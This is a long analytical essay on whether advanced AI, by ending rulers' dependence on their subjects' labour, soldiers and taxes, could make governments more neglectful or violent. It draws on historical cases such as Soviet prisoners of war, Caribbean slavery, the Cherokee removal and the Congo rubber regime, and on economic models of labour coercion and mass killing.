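# Would rulers who no longer need their subjects, because of AI, treat them more cruelly?

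## The claim that AI would free rulers from their subjects

Governments rely on their subjects for most of what they need, including food, office staff, soldiers and taxes. One tradition in the social sciences holds that this dependence has restrained rulers, because a ruler loses the harvest if the peasants starve and the army if the soldiers desert.

Since 2025 a number of writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that it could end rulers' need for their subjects and weaken the restraint that this need places on rulers. Much of the earlier work on the dangers of advanced AI dealt with systems that escape human control, or with criminals and terrorists who misuse them. These writers worry about what people already in charge might do, or stop doing, once machines did the work, the fighting and the earning.

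A ruler here is whoever controls a state, whether one person, a party or a small elite. Rulers depend on their subjects when they need something only subjects can supply, and are independent when they can get everything they need without them, in this case from AI and machines. The argument assumes AI and robots well beyond present systems. The AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and the robots do the physical part.

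### The argument in premises

Stripped down, the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Rulers treat their subjects tolerably in part because they need them.
2. AI could supply the labour, the armed force, the administration and the revenue that rulers now get from subjects.
3. AI could therefore remove that part of the reason for restraint.

Rulers who no longer needed their subjects would treat them worse only if needing them had prevented more harm than it caused, and if no other restraint made up for its loss. Needing people can cause harm because it gives rulers a reason to control them, just as a slave owner chains his slaves because he needs them.

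Drago and Laine (2025) named this argument in a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse*. They define the curse as powerful actors (states, corporations and other large organisations) losing their incentive to invest in people when they create and use general intelligence. They argue that such actors care about ordinary people because people provide a return on investment, through taxes or profits, and because people can affect whether the actors keep power, by voting or credibly threatening revolt. They model the curse on the rentier state, which lives mainly on rents (income from owning a resource, such as oil, that needs little work from the population) and so has less reason to make its people productive.

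In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion as part of a broader argument about economies, cultures and states. They argue that these systems serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them explicitly, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. In their view, a state's good treatment of its citizens is largely a byproduct of this dependence, which observers underrate because nobody has ever seen a state without it. They concede that societies which relied wholly on human beings have still revoked rights and committed genocide. They claim only that a system that needs people leaves them some influence and eventually collapses if it fails to meet their basic needs.

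Both works conflate a ruler's need for people with a ruler's fear of them. Votes and revolts belong under fear, or more exactly under accountability, the power of those affected to remove or punish a government that fails them. A ruler who no longer needed anyone's work might still face an election, though it is disputed whether the election would still mean much. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that democracy ultimately rests on the population's economic necessity, and that the implicit bargain may stop working without it. If so, accountability would disappear along with rulers' dependence on their subjects. Otherwise, voters could keep control of their government even after the country automated its whole economy.

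The words "in part" in the first premise also matter. At their most emphatic, Drago and Laine say that powerful actors care about people only for the two reasons above and not out of kindness. In another chapter they are more careful, and attribute states' growing concern for people over the past few centuries to the moral and political changes that followed the Enlightenment, greater wealth and better technology, and incentives. They expect AI to remove the incentives, greatly increase wealth, and affect the moral inheritance in some complicated way. This second version is easier to defend, but it leaves much more open.

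### What rulers need from subjects

Dependence takes four forms, and each gives subjects a different hold on the ruler.

Rulers most plainly need their subjects for labour. When a city's bus drivers stay at home for a day, many offices open late and the mayor has to talk to the drivers. People can withhold work that matters, and a state that wants good work has a reason to keep its workers healthy and teach them to read. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, attributes schools, roads, dependable courts and safety nets largely to this motive. A common reply is that people will keep some jobs because customers prefer humans. Most parents, for example, would rather have a person than a machine teach their children. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well still want human teachers, but the state will lose its economic reason to pay for schools. This is a good answer for governments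 that consider only economic returns, but a weaker one where parents can vote the government out.

Rulers also need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. A police officer sent to clear a square may recognise neighbours in the crowd and find a reason to go slowly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments are restrained in two ways because people staff the police, the army and the intelligence services. If a government does too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits, its own forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individuals and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both restraints. Amodei links the second to cruelty, arguing that autocracies today have to act through people, who often have limits to how inhumane they will be, and that AI-enabled autocracies would not have to.

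The same reasoning applies to the courts and the civil service. Officials and judges decide what laws mean in practice, and their leniency, such as a clerk accepting a late application, helps keep a state bearable. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over some of the work of drafting and interpreting laws and judging cases. Human discretion would shrink, and the law might grow too complex for people to use without a machine's help. They add that rulers would have reason to welcome the change, because AI systems that a ruler really controls do not take bribes, build up power bases of their own or object on principle.

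The claim that AI would free rulers from their subjects assumes a lot. Drago and Laine note that an automated army no longer needs many people's assent to act, and that code can determine who may command it, as social norms once did. They leave open whether this makes coups easier or harder. A ruler with such an army would no longer need soldiers but might depend heavily on the few people who maintain the software.

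Rulers also depend on their subjects for taxes. A shopkeeper who takes cash can leave half the day's sales out of the books, so the state collects well only where shops prosper and their owners mostly cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI produced most of the output, it would also generate most of the tax revenue, and states would have less reason to develop their citizens' skills. Drago and Laine expect the money to come from taxes on AI companies and the firms that use their systems. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of tax revenue in the average member state of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. If that share rose sharply while income tax's share fell, Drago and Laine would see it as a sign that the curse had begun.

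The fourth need, information, gets less attention in this literature. Rulers who frighten people learn less from them. A villager who notices that the well water has begun to smell may not tell the district office if the last person to complain lost his job. AI might loosen this constraint too. Amodei describes a system that reads a population's electronic communications, gauges public feeling and detects disloyalty before it grows. Detecting disloyalty is different from learning that the water is bad, but a system that reads everything would presumably do both.

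A ruler can lose one of these needs and keep the others. Oil frees a government from needing most taxes, but someone still has to work the wells, run the ministries and guard the palace. Drago and Laine expect AI to go further than oil because it could replace people in the economy, the army and the bureaucracy together. Unlike AI, oil also runs out, so an oil state has a long-term reason to develop its people.

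### How far the claim goes

This could happen even under well-meaning rulers, because competition would wear down their good intentions. Drago and Laine point out that a state which taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind a rival that put the money into more AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure at every level, because decision-makers who insist on keeping people involved lose out to those who don't.

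If the state hands out the wealth that AI creates, citizens will depend on its payments while it no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues observe that this shifts economic leverage from citizens to the state. People could live comfortably but have no way to make the state keep supporting them.

Forecasts of where this would end vary widely. Drago and Laine's best case is a richer, more unequal and socially frozen version of Norway, where nearly everyone lives well on a common source of wealth. In their worse cases, people depend on "benevolent charity", or cannot earn enough to live and no one steps in. The worst is extinction. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may stay prosperous while their influence fades, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They say politicians may also lose control, with AI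 systems in effect making the decisions. That is a different danger from a human ruler who keeps control and no longer needs anyone, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

Drago and Laine deny that the outcome is inevitable. *The Intelligence Curse* grants that an incentive to do something does not guarantee that it will happen, and that cultures, governments and institutions have strong inertia. They argue that incentives prevail in the long run, but this is a historical claim that premises about AI cannot settle.

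### Four sources of harm

"Worse treatment" covers several kinds of harm with different causes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a single scenario in which a state that has become independent of its citizens is both indifferent to human interests and actively hostile to human involvement. The difference between indifference and hostility might matter a good deal to the people affected. Four sources of harm need to be considered separately, because a ruler's independence would not change them all in the same direction.

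Exploitation is harm done to people in order to extract work or goods from them. An overseer beats a field hand so that he will pick faster. If a machine picks faster still and costs less, the beating has no purpose, so independence ought to end most harm of this type. But independence might arrive piecemeal, and then the people whom employers no longer need can make life harder for those they still need. In *Exploitation and Oppression in Erik Olin Wright's Social Theory*, a study of the American sociologist, Peschanski draws on Marx's idea of the industrial reserve army, the unemployed who stand ready to replace anyone in work. He argues that even people who look superfluous to exploiters affect how exploitation works. Rulers may also still want land, which Drago and Laine expect to keep its value, along with energy, after labour has lost its own. A ruler who wants land but has no use for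 the people living on it has a motive to drive them off or kill them. That would be instrumental violence, which serves a further aim, and the ruler's need for his subjects would no longer restrain it.

Repression, meaning coercion that a state uses against people it sees as a threat to its rule, could increase or decrease. It would become easier, because a ruler who imprisons a strike leader loses no output if the factory runs itself, and if machines make the arrest, no officer can refuse. But workers who cannot stop the factory are also less of a threat, and a ruler who feels safe has less reason to attack anyone. Repression might also change more in form than in amount. A state could deny everyone freedom while using violence against few people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that prevents unrest so early that life is very safe and meaningful protest is impossible.

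Neglect means letting people suffer or die when the state could afford to prevent it. This is the central harm in *The Intelligence Curse*, and it can happen without ill will if clinics bring the state no revenue. A ruler who doesn't need his subjects has no self-interested reason to spend money on them. But if AI multiplies wealth as its developers hope, feeding and treating everyone would take only a small fraction of it, and even a weak sense of obligation might be enough to make the ruler do so. Kulveit and colleagues warn, however, that AI industries could bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until even necessities became expensive in a rich economy.

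Expressive violence, or cruelty for its own sake, acts on a belief, a hatred or a wish to dominate, whether or not it brings any other gain. Independence makes it easier for rulers to act on hatreds they already have, though it creates no new ones, because they no longer need the victims' work and taxes or people willing to do the killing. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that an ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, but might not if AI systems could spread it. However, some cruelty comes from guards and soldiers who go beyond their orders, which machines under tight control would presumably not do. The amount of cruelty would then depend far more than it does now on what the ruler wanted.

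An automated state could therefore end forced labour and let its former workers go hungry, or feed them all and persecute one minority among them. Whether suffering rose or fell would depend on two things. The first is which restraints would survive, meaning anything that has made cruelty or neglect difficult, unthinkable or against a ruler's interests. These include the ruler's need for his subjects, elections, the fear of revolt, pressure from other states and the ruler's own conscience, and it isn't obvious that AI would weaken them all equally. The second is whether indifference would become the main cause of suffering, ahead of the wish to use people, control them or hurt them. This affects which protections are worth building, because a guaranteed income helps people whose ruler is indifferent to them but does very little for people whose ruler hates them.

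## Labour: how needing workers protected people and how it harmed them

Labour is the need that AI would most obviously remove. It is hard to tell how much this need protects people in ordinary countries, because workers there can usually also vote, strike or leave. Captives, slaves and colonial subjects had far less power, so any changes in their treatment are easier to trace to changes in demand for their work.

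### Soviet prisoners of war in German hands

The German army captured 3.35 million Soviet soldiers in the six months after it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Two million of them died within a few months, according to *Soviet prisoners of war*, an account by the Munich museum NS-Dokumentationszentrum München. Most died of hunger, cold and disease. The army and the SS also shot prisoners they identified as Jews or Communist officials.

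German planners expected a quick victory and had little use for Soviet prisoners of war. According to an article that Seidel posted on a German history-teaching site, the authorities at first regarded them as "useless eaters". The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum puts the death toll in October 1941 at almost 5,000 a day. Camp authorities on the eastern front cut rations that month, knowing that many prisoners would die. Historians still disagree about how much of this was due to ideology and how much to a failure to plan for so many captives. But the historian Stelzl-Marx (2002) points out in *Zwischen Vernichtung und Arbeitseinsatz* ("Between Extermination and Labour") that the German population did not yet face serious shortages.

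By late autumn the quick victory had not come, and the German leadership decided to use Soviet labour in Germany. In January 1942 Hitler authorised better treatment of the Soviet prisoners because the war economy was desperately short of workers, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Forced Labor*. Their rations improved only slightly and remained far below those of other prisoners.

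After the first winter, a Soviet prisoner's chance of dying in any given month was several times lower than before. Some 60% of the men captured in 1941 were dead by early 1942. Germany captured about 2.35 million more by 1945, so at most 3.7 million men were held after that first winter, and between 1 million and 1.3 million of them died over the next three years.

The need for workers can explain only part of that fall in deaths. The weakest men had already died, the winter ended, and the army captured far fewer soldiers after the battle of Moscow, so the camps had fewer new arrivals to feed and house. The improvement also came late. According to an account on the military-history site Weapons and Warfare, the first measures to reduce deaths began in December 1941 and succeeded the following spring. The shortage of workers probably saved a great many lives, but we cannot tell from these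 totals how many.

Germany's need for labour protected only some of its prisoners. From October 1941, according to a Weapons and Warfare account, camp staff sorted prisoners into fit and unfit for labour, and left the unfit to die. Deaths stayed very high even among the fit, because overseers overworked and brutalised them. Death rates soared again in 1943 and 1944, although Germany needed labour as badly as ever. A Munich museum attributes more than a million deaths to the forced labour itself.

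One reason is that the war economy needed the prisoners but the guards did not. A guard who beat a miner to death lost nothing, since another prisoner would replace him the next morning. Orders from above to keep prisoners alive often had no effect in the camps.

Prisoners could have stronger protection than their labour. According to Stelzl-Marx, nearly 60% of Soviet prisoners died, compared with 4% of Americans in the same camp system. At Stalag XVII B, a camp in Austria, four of about 4,000 American non-commissioned officers died, compared with one in ten Soviet prisoners. The Geneva Convention of 1929 exempted non-commissioned officers from compulsory work other than supervision, so the Americans did not owe their survival to their usefulness. Stelzl-Marx attributes the difference to Nazi racial ideology and to the fear that an enemy state would retaliate against the Germans it held.

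The need for workers also did little to restrain killing that the Nazi regime wanted for its own sake. In 1942, when the labour shortage was at its worst, the SS murdered millions of Jews in occupied Poland.

### Slaves in the British Caribbean after 1807

A slave owner had a longer-term interest in keeping his workers alive than a camp guard did, because he owned them for life. But as long as ships kept bringing captives from Africa, he could work one slave to death and buy another.

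In 1807 Parliament banned the British slave trade. Slavery stayed legal until the 1830s, so owners kept nearly all their power, but a slave who died became much harder to replace. If being needed protects workers, owners should have started treating slaves better after the ban.

Some owners did respond, for example by lightening the work of pregnant women and rewarding mothers whose children survived. Yet deaths continued to exceed births in most of the sugar colonies until emancipation, with Barbados the best-known exception. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that needing workers protects them, because the slave trade had brought mostly young adults. Once the trade stopped, the slave population aged, and deaths could outnumber births even on an estate where conditions had improved. The improvements are also weaker evidence for the idea than they seem, because abolitionists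 in Britain were pressing for better treatment in the same years and owners may have been responding to them.

At most, the ban seems to have strengthened a weak restraint. Owners had a reason to keep slaves alive, but they still made their money from sugar, and cutting cane for long hours under the whip wore people out. Owners therefore had to trade off this year's harvest against the health of their workforce in ten years.

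### Colonies that wanted land

Some colonisers had little use for native people's labour. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, describes settler colonialism as "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal". Elimination here includes killing native people, but also driving them away, confining them or absorbing them until they no longer exist as a separate people with a claim to the land. He holds that settlers' main motive is access to territory, whatever they say about race or civilisation. Colonisers who depend on native labour, by contrast, need the native people to stay.

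In the American state of Georgia in the 1830s, planters relied on the labour of enslaved Africans but had no use for that of the Cherokee, a nation of farmers with a written constitution. White settlers wanted the Cherokee's land, and Cherokee farming was an obstacle because people with houses and orchards were unlikely to move on. In 1838 the United States Army rounded up the Cherokee and forced them to go west of the Mississippi, and thousands died in the camps and on the journey. Georgia's planters had gone to great lengths to remove the Cherokee, but they wanted more enslaved Africans and also went to great lengths to stop them from leaving.

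This supports the idea that being needed can keep people alive and in place, though it can also bring them terrible suffering. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of needing labour, because settler colonies differed from other colonies in many other ways, including the number of settlers, and larger groups could take land by force more easily. Imported diseases also killed huge numbers of people in the Americas, including some whose labour the colonisers badly wanted. Still, Wolfe identifies a danger, the wish for land, that would remain or grow if rulers no longer needed labour.

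### Forced rubber collection in the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium held the Congo Free State as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. He was among the colonial rulers who depended most directly on their subjects' labour, yet he was also among those who treated their subjects worst. The invention of the pneumatic tyre had sharply increased demand for rubber. Rubber vines grew wild in the forests of the upper Congo, and Leopold needed people to go in and tap them.

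Lowes and Montero describe the system in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021). In 1892 Leopold gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, exclusive rights to the rubber in two river basins. The companies' agents counted the men in each village and demanded about 4 kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. In one district, collecting this much took a man around ten days out of fourteen, and longer as nearby vines ran out.

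Armed sentries enforced the quota. A trading post might have 25 to 80 sentries with rifles, and another 65 to 100 with older guns in the surrounding villages. The companies recruited most of them from other parts of the Congo so that they would be willing to use violence. When a man fell short, the sentries might flog him, imprison him, hold his family for ransom or kill him. Soldiers had to turn in a human hand for every bullet they fired, to prove they had not wasted it. Chiefs who refused to cooperate were deposed or killed.

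Men who spent most of their time in the forest could not tend their fields, so famine followed, and disease spread among the hungry. Lowes and Montero cite an estimate that 10 million people, about half the population, died in the Congo between 1880 and 1920. The figure is rough because nobody had counted the population at the start. It includes deaths from hunger and illness as well as killings.

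Leopold's companies needed workers, but they had little reason to care whether a particular worker would be alive in ten years. Tapping a vine took no training and hardly any equipment, so the companies lost no investment when a worker died. Their agents earned more when workers brought in more rubber. The vines were nearly exhausted by 1905, and plantations in Asia and South America were about to undercut wild rubber. The companies Abir and Anversoise left in 1906, as supplies ran out and criticism in Europe grew.

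Lowes and Montero measure the system's long-run effects on the region by comparing people who now live just inside the old concession borders with people just outside them. This method, a regression discontinuity, works if the two groups were alike before the concessions existed. The borders followed the edges of river basins that Europeans had barely explored, and match no present-day political or ethnic boundary. Rainfall, elevation, disease conditions and earlier population density were similar on both sides.

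Using household surveys from 2007 and 2014, Lowes and Montero find that people living just inside the former rubber concessions have about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, in a region where the average is about five. They are also about 26% less wealthy, and women and children are shorter for their age. When Lowes and Montero made the same comparison at the edges of other large Congolese river basins, most of the gaps were smaller, so geography is an unlikely explanation. They have no data on who fled during the rubber years, but they calculate that flight could explain the whole gap only if a very large share of the most able people had left.

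They also surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town on the old border, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs of villages inside the concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they did less to maintain roads and schools. The companies had installed chiefs who would enforce the quotas, and some of those families apparently still rule. People from these villages were more trusting and more willing to share money, perhaps because they had learned to rely on each other instead of their chiefs.

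These results concern schooling and wealth a century later, and they reflect the whole system, including the chiefs, so they cannot isolate the effect of the violence. The villages outside the border belonged to the same king, and traders could buy rubber there too, but those traders did not have the companies' monopoly or the same armed support. The difference in later schooling and wealth therefore fits the view that demand for labour does most harm when those who want the labour can take it by force.

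### Why scarce labour can free workers or enslave them

When workers become scarce, employers need each one more, so they might treat them better or use force to keep them. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model in which either can happen.

An employer is matched with a worker. Her work succeeds with probability *a*, which depends on her effort, and the effort costs her *c*(*a*). Success yields *x* units of output, which sell at a price *P*. The employer sets a wage for success and a punishment for failure. He also chooses an amount of coercion, *g*, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call guns. The term covers armed guards, but also confiscated identity papers and courts that favour him. Guns cost him ηχ(*g*), where η is high if the law forbids slavery and low if the law supports it.

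A worker who refuses the offer gets *ū* − *g*. Here *ū* is her outside option, meaning what she could expect elsewhere, and *g* is the harm that the employer can do to her as she leaves. He needs to offer her only as much as she would get by refusing, so the wage he pays for success comes to

*w* = (1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*) + *c*(*a*) + *ū* − *g*.

Each extra unit of coercion lowers this wage by one unit. The employer pays the wage only when the work succeeds, so he saves one unit with probability *a*. He goes on adding guns until the cost of the last one equals that saving:

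ηχ′(*g*) = *a*.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the more effort an employer wants from workers, the more he gains by coercing them. Higher prices for what they produce or a more productive workplace make effort more valuable, and so increase coercion. Better options elsewhere reduce it, because they make hard work more expensive to obtain, so the employer asks for less effort and gains less from coercion. A worker's welfare equals the value of her outside option minus the coercion used against her, so she is worse off under a more productive employer. A market in slaves harms the slaves for the same reason, by moving them to the owners who can get the most out of them.

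If a plague kills many of the workers, less gets produced, so *P* rises and coercion becomes more profitable. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that this is why slavery and serfdom arise where labour is scarce. But the survivors can also earn more in a nearby town, so *ū* rises and coercion becomes less profitable. Coercion increases if the value of what a worker can produce, *Px*, rises by more than the wage she could earn outside, and decreases if it rises by less.

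Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this to explain why serfdom declined in Western Europe after the Black Death, but tightened in Eastern Europe when population fell there. Western peasants could run away to growing towns. In Eastern Europe, towns were few and weak, and Western demand kept grain prices high. They offer this explanation as plausible but do not test it. They do cite Naidu and Yuchtman's study of nineteenth-century Britain, where employers could prosecute workers who broke their contracts. Its findings fit the idea that higher demand for labour leads to more coercion.

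The model's large omission for this question is the employer's interest in the worker's health. It assumes that punishment costs him nothing and never kills or cripples her, so it can explain why a planter uses the whip but not why he might call a doctor. It also treats effort as the thing employers want most. That fits digging a ditch, which a man with a grudge can do, but few owners would trust him with an expensive machine. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that coercion is rarer in work that calls for care or for skills specific to one employer, partly because workers avoid learning skills that would make them more worth coercing.

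By the same reasoning, AI could worsen coercion at work before reducing it. Where machines make a product cheaply, its price, *P*, falls, and forcing people to make it is no longer profitable. But the people who lose their jobs join Marx's reserve army, which lowers every worker's outside option, *ū*. In the model, employers in trades that machines cannot yet do would then coerce their workers more. A guaranteed income that did not depend on employers would help by raising *ū*. Once human effort was worth less than it cost to obtain, coercion for the sake of output would end in every trade. Workers would then receive the full value of their outside option, which might by that time be very little.

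### Harms that would end and harms that would spread

If machines did all the work more cheaply than people, a ruler would have no economic reason to set rubber quotas, take hostages to enforce them, raid villages for slaves or stop peasants from leaving an estate. These practices are among the worst things that rulers and masters have done, and they have not disappeared. In the 2000s, the International Labour Organization estimated that 12.3 million people were in forced labour, a figure cited by Acemoglu and Wolitzky. About two-thirds of them were in private farms, mines, households and similar workplaces. Another 14% were in forced sex work, and cheap machines would not necessarily remove the demand for that.

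The harms that could spread are those that the need for workers had discouraged. Commanders fed Soviet prisoners a little better once they wanted them to work in the mines, but let those who could not work starve. Settlers who did not need the Cherokee's labour expelled them. A government that needed nobody's labour would lose this reason to keep captives alive, treat the sick or let people stay on land it wanted.

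The need for labour never gave forced labourers much protection. It protected those who were fit to work, when replacements were scarce and their masters expected to profit from them later. Guards and agents who lost nothing when a labourer died often ignored it. Most forced labourers would gain more from the end of forced labour than they would lose by giving up this protection, provided that someone still fed them.

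Free workers have benefited from being needed mainly because they could change employers, which made employers compete to keep them. If AI ended the need for labour, they would lose that protection without escaping forced labour, because nobody coerces them now. In a country where most people already choose their own jobs, the loss of protection would therefore be much greater than the reduction in cruelty.

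## A model of when rulers kill people whose work is worth little

The rulers of the Soviet prisoners, the Cherokee and the Congolese rubber tappers also differed in ideology and military situation, so it is hard to tell from these cases how much the value of people's labour mattered by itself. In *Strategic Mass Killings*, the economists Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) try to isolate its effect with a formal model of when a group in power would profit from mass killing, the deliberate killing of large numbers of defenceless people outside combat. They predict that mass killing is most likely where natural resources bring in large rents and labour produces little.

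In *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities*, a survey of the statistical studies, Hoeffler (2016) argues that strategic and economic motives explain many of the deaths in mass killings. Some scholars doubt that profit has much to do with mass killing, since killers often choose victims for their identity and seem to gain nothing by killing them. If Hoeffler is right, mass killing should be more common where the killers have more to gain from it.

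Rohner (2017), in *The Economics of Conflict and Peace*, describes a trade-off for a government that kills or expels part of a minority. The government can take a larger share of the national wealth, but the total shrinks because fewer people are working. Where most income comes from farms and workshops, the government would usually lose more than it gained by killing. Oil wells need few local workers, so they would produce almost as much if the surrounding villages were empty.

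### When peace holds

In the model by Esteban and colleagues, two groups share a country. Call the ruler's group *i*, with *N*ᵢ members, and his subjects *j*, with *N*ⱼ members. Together they make up the population, *N*. In each period they have a surplus to divide:

*S* = β*N* + *R*.

Here β is what one person produces and *R* is rents, the part of the surplus that needs nobody's work.

The groups can agree on how to divide the surplus or fight over it. A war destroys a one-time amount *d*. Each group's chance of winning equals its share of the population, so a group of 60 in a country of 100 would win six times out of ten. Subjects therefore produce output but also pose a threat. A large group can demand a large part of the surplus in return for not fighting, and a ruler who kills some of its members reduces how much it can demand.

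The last term, δ, is the weight people give to all future periods together. It lies between 0 and 1, and the present period gets the remaining 1 − δ. A ruler who plans to pass the country on to his grandchildren has a δ close to 1, and one who expects to flee next month has a δ close to 0.

Suppose that the winner of a war has unlimited power, so he can keep the whole surplus and kill as many of the losers as he likes. Peace then holds only if

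*R* < (*d* − β*N*)(1 − δ) + δβ*N*ⱼ.

The first part of the right-hand side covers the present period. War destroys *d*, which is a reason to avoid it, but it also lets the winner seize β*N*, everything the population has just produced. The second part, δβ*N*ⱼ, is what group *j* would have produced in later periods, which the winner loses by killing them.

The trade-off is easier to see after moving some terms across:

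(1 − δ)(*S* − *d*) + δ*R* < δβ*N*ⱼ.

The left side is what the ruler gains by winning, which is whatever the war leaves of this period's surplus plus the rents of every later period. The right side is the value of the future work of the people he would kill. Peace lasts only as long as their work is worth more than what he would gain.

### What happens as labour loses its value

The table shows how the limit on rents changes as each person produces less, when there are 40 people in the ruling group and 60 subjects, a war destroys 20 units and δ is 0.9.

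| Output per person, β | Present period, (*d* − β*N*)(1 − δ) | Victims' future output, δβ*N*ⱼ | Peace holds only if rents are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 54 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the country earns 30 units of oil rent per period, peace can hold when each person produces 1 unit. It fails when each person produces a tenth of a unit, even if the oil rent, the groups and the cost of war stay the same.

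When people produce nothing, only the damage a war would do protects them. This protection is weak because the ruler would suffer the damage once but collect the rents every period. To a ruler with a δ of 0.9, losing 20 units once is as bad as losing 2 every period from now on.

In the model, automation would lower β and raise *R*. A country that produced 100 units entirely by human labour would have no rents, so it would be well below the limit of 46. If machines did all the work and still produced 100 units, rents would be 100 and the limit would be 2. Peace would then hold only if a war would destroy more than 1,000 units, or ten periods' income. A war could conceivably destroy that much if it wrecked the power stations and data centres on which the machines depended, which are much easier to destroy than oil in the ground. However, the condition above assumes that rents survive the war.

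Productive work doesn't protect people from every ruler. A higher β increases what the ruler would lose later by killing his subjects, but it also increases what he could seize now. The future loss outweighs the immediate gain only if δ exceeds *N*/(*N* + *N*ⱼ), which is 0.625 in this example. If δ is 0.5 and each person produces 1 unit, the limit on rents is −10, so peace fails even in a country with no rents. If people produce nothing, the limit is 10. A ruler who cares little about the future is therefore more dangerous to productive subjects than to unproductive ones. The Congo rubber companies were in a similar position because their vines were running out.

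### Evidence from countries with oil

Esteban and colleagues tested the model on data for 1960 to 2007, comparing both countries and ethnic groups. They report that both comparisons confirm the role of oil, gas and diamonds in mass killing. In a 2014 draft of their article, they estimated the yearly risk of mass killing at 3.3% for a country with no oil and 5.9% for one whose oil production equals 75% of its gross domestic product (GDP).

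The risk was thus nearly twice as high, but this compares extremes. Very few countries have ever earned three-quarters of their GDP from oil, so the higher figure depends heavily on extrapolating from countries with smaller shares. By comparison, Hoeffler cites a study in which countries with an earlier genocide or political mass murder were more than three times as likely to have another.

According to Hoeffler's summary of the published results, mass killing was also less common in countries with higher GDP per person and more trade. The GDP result fits the model because GDP per person measures what people produce, though very roughly. Oil also raises GDP per person, and rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides the productivity of their workers.

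The comparison of ethnic groups supports the model more directly. Civilians were at higher risk if their group was involved in a civil war, and also if there was oil, diamonds or good soil. Land is valuable to whoever holds it, and a government can bring in its own supporters to farm it, so the result for soil resembles what happened to the Cherokee.

The results for democracy are less reassuring. In the 2014 draft, democracy is no longer statistically significant once Esteban and colleagues control for other differences between countries, and Hoeffler likewise reports no robust link in the published article. Voters' power to remove a government may still protect them, though. One of the controls is civil war, and if democracies have less mass killing partly because they have fewer civil wars, comparing countries with the same record of war hides that benefit.

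Other researchers have not consistently found the link with resources. Hoeffler's survey includes a study by Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, covering 1960 to 1999, that found no significant relationship between income from natural resources and genocide. Besançon, who studied 1960 to 2001, found some evidence of a relationship. Both counted genocides in which more than 300 people died, whereas Esteban and colleagues used a broader category of mass killing. This difference may partly explain why the results disagree.

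There have also been only about fifty episodes of mass killing since the Second World War, in a small number of countries. The draft's comparison of countries does not use country fixed effects, a method that compares each country with itself at other times. It therefore cannot rule out that oil producers had more mass killing because of something else they had in common, such as borders that colonial powers drew across ethnic homelands. Rohner regards such hidden differences as a general weakness of comparisons between countries, and recommends studying differences within countries, where groups at least live under the same national institutions.

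Cause and effect may also run the other way, with violence raising oil's share of GDP. Farms and shops close when a country slides into violence, while a guarded oil field may keep pumping. Hoeffler notes that few of the statistical studies deal with problems like this, and she calls the factors they identify correlates rather than causes.

Even if oil makes mass killing more likely, the reason may not be the one in the model. Hoeffler reports that about 93% of mass atrocities between 1900 and 2013 took place during civil wars. Armed groups in civil wars need food, money and information, and those that must get these from local people have a reason to treat them tolerably. She cites Weinstein's work on rebel movements, which found more violence against civilians where rebels had foreign sponsors or sold natural resources. On this account, oil endangers civilians because armed groups no longer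 need their support, whatever the civilians' work is worth. That is still an effect of no longer depending on civilians, and the figures for oil cannot separate it from the effect that Esteban and colleagues describe.

The model also leaves out the difficulty of finding people to do the killing. Research that Hoeffler cites found that leaders in Bosnia and Rwanda struggled to use regular armed forces against civilians and recruited thugs instead, including criminals released from prison. About a tenth of the perpetrators in Rwanda caused 83% of the deaths. Rulers with machines that obeyed any order would not have this difficulty.

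All this evidence concerns mass killing. Oil may affect everyday repression differently, since a government can jail its critics for years without killing anyone.

### Why a guaranteed share can endanger people

In the 2015 article, one condition that makes mass killing more likely is a limit on how a ruler may divide the rents. This is surprising, because a rule that guarantees the weaker group a minimum share is meant to protect it. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) explain in *Strategic Mass Killings*, an earlier version of the study, that the minimum share depends on the group's size, so a ruler can increase his own side's share of future rents by killing members of the weaker group.

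Suppose a country lives entirely on 100 units of rent, and a treaty entitles each group to a share in proportion to its numbers. The ruler's group of 40 people gets 40 units and the other 60 people get 60. If he kills 50 of the other group, the 10 survivors are a fifth of the remaining population and entitled to 20 units, while his group's income doubles to 80. If there were no treaty and he had no fear of losing a war, he could have kept all 100 units from the start and would have gained nothing by killing anyone.

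This motive exists only if a ruler can get away with killing people but not with breaking the sharing rule. That can happen when outsiders impose a settlement and then fail to protect the people it favours. According to *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings*, a 2016 chapter on the same model, mass killings typically come at the end of civil wars and sometimes follow outside pressure on the group in power. In August 1993 the Rwandan government signed a peace agreement that promised a largely Tutsi rebel movement seats in the cabinet and 40% of the army's troops. Extremists who opposed the agreement began the genocide of the Tutsi eight months later. The war and years of ethnic propaganda also contributed, so the case illustrates the mechanism but does not prove it.

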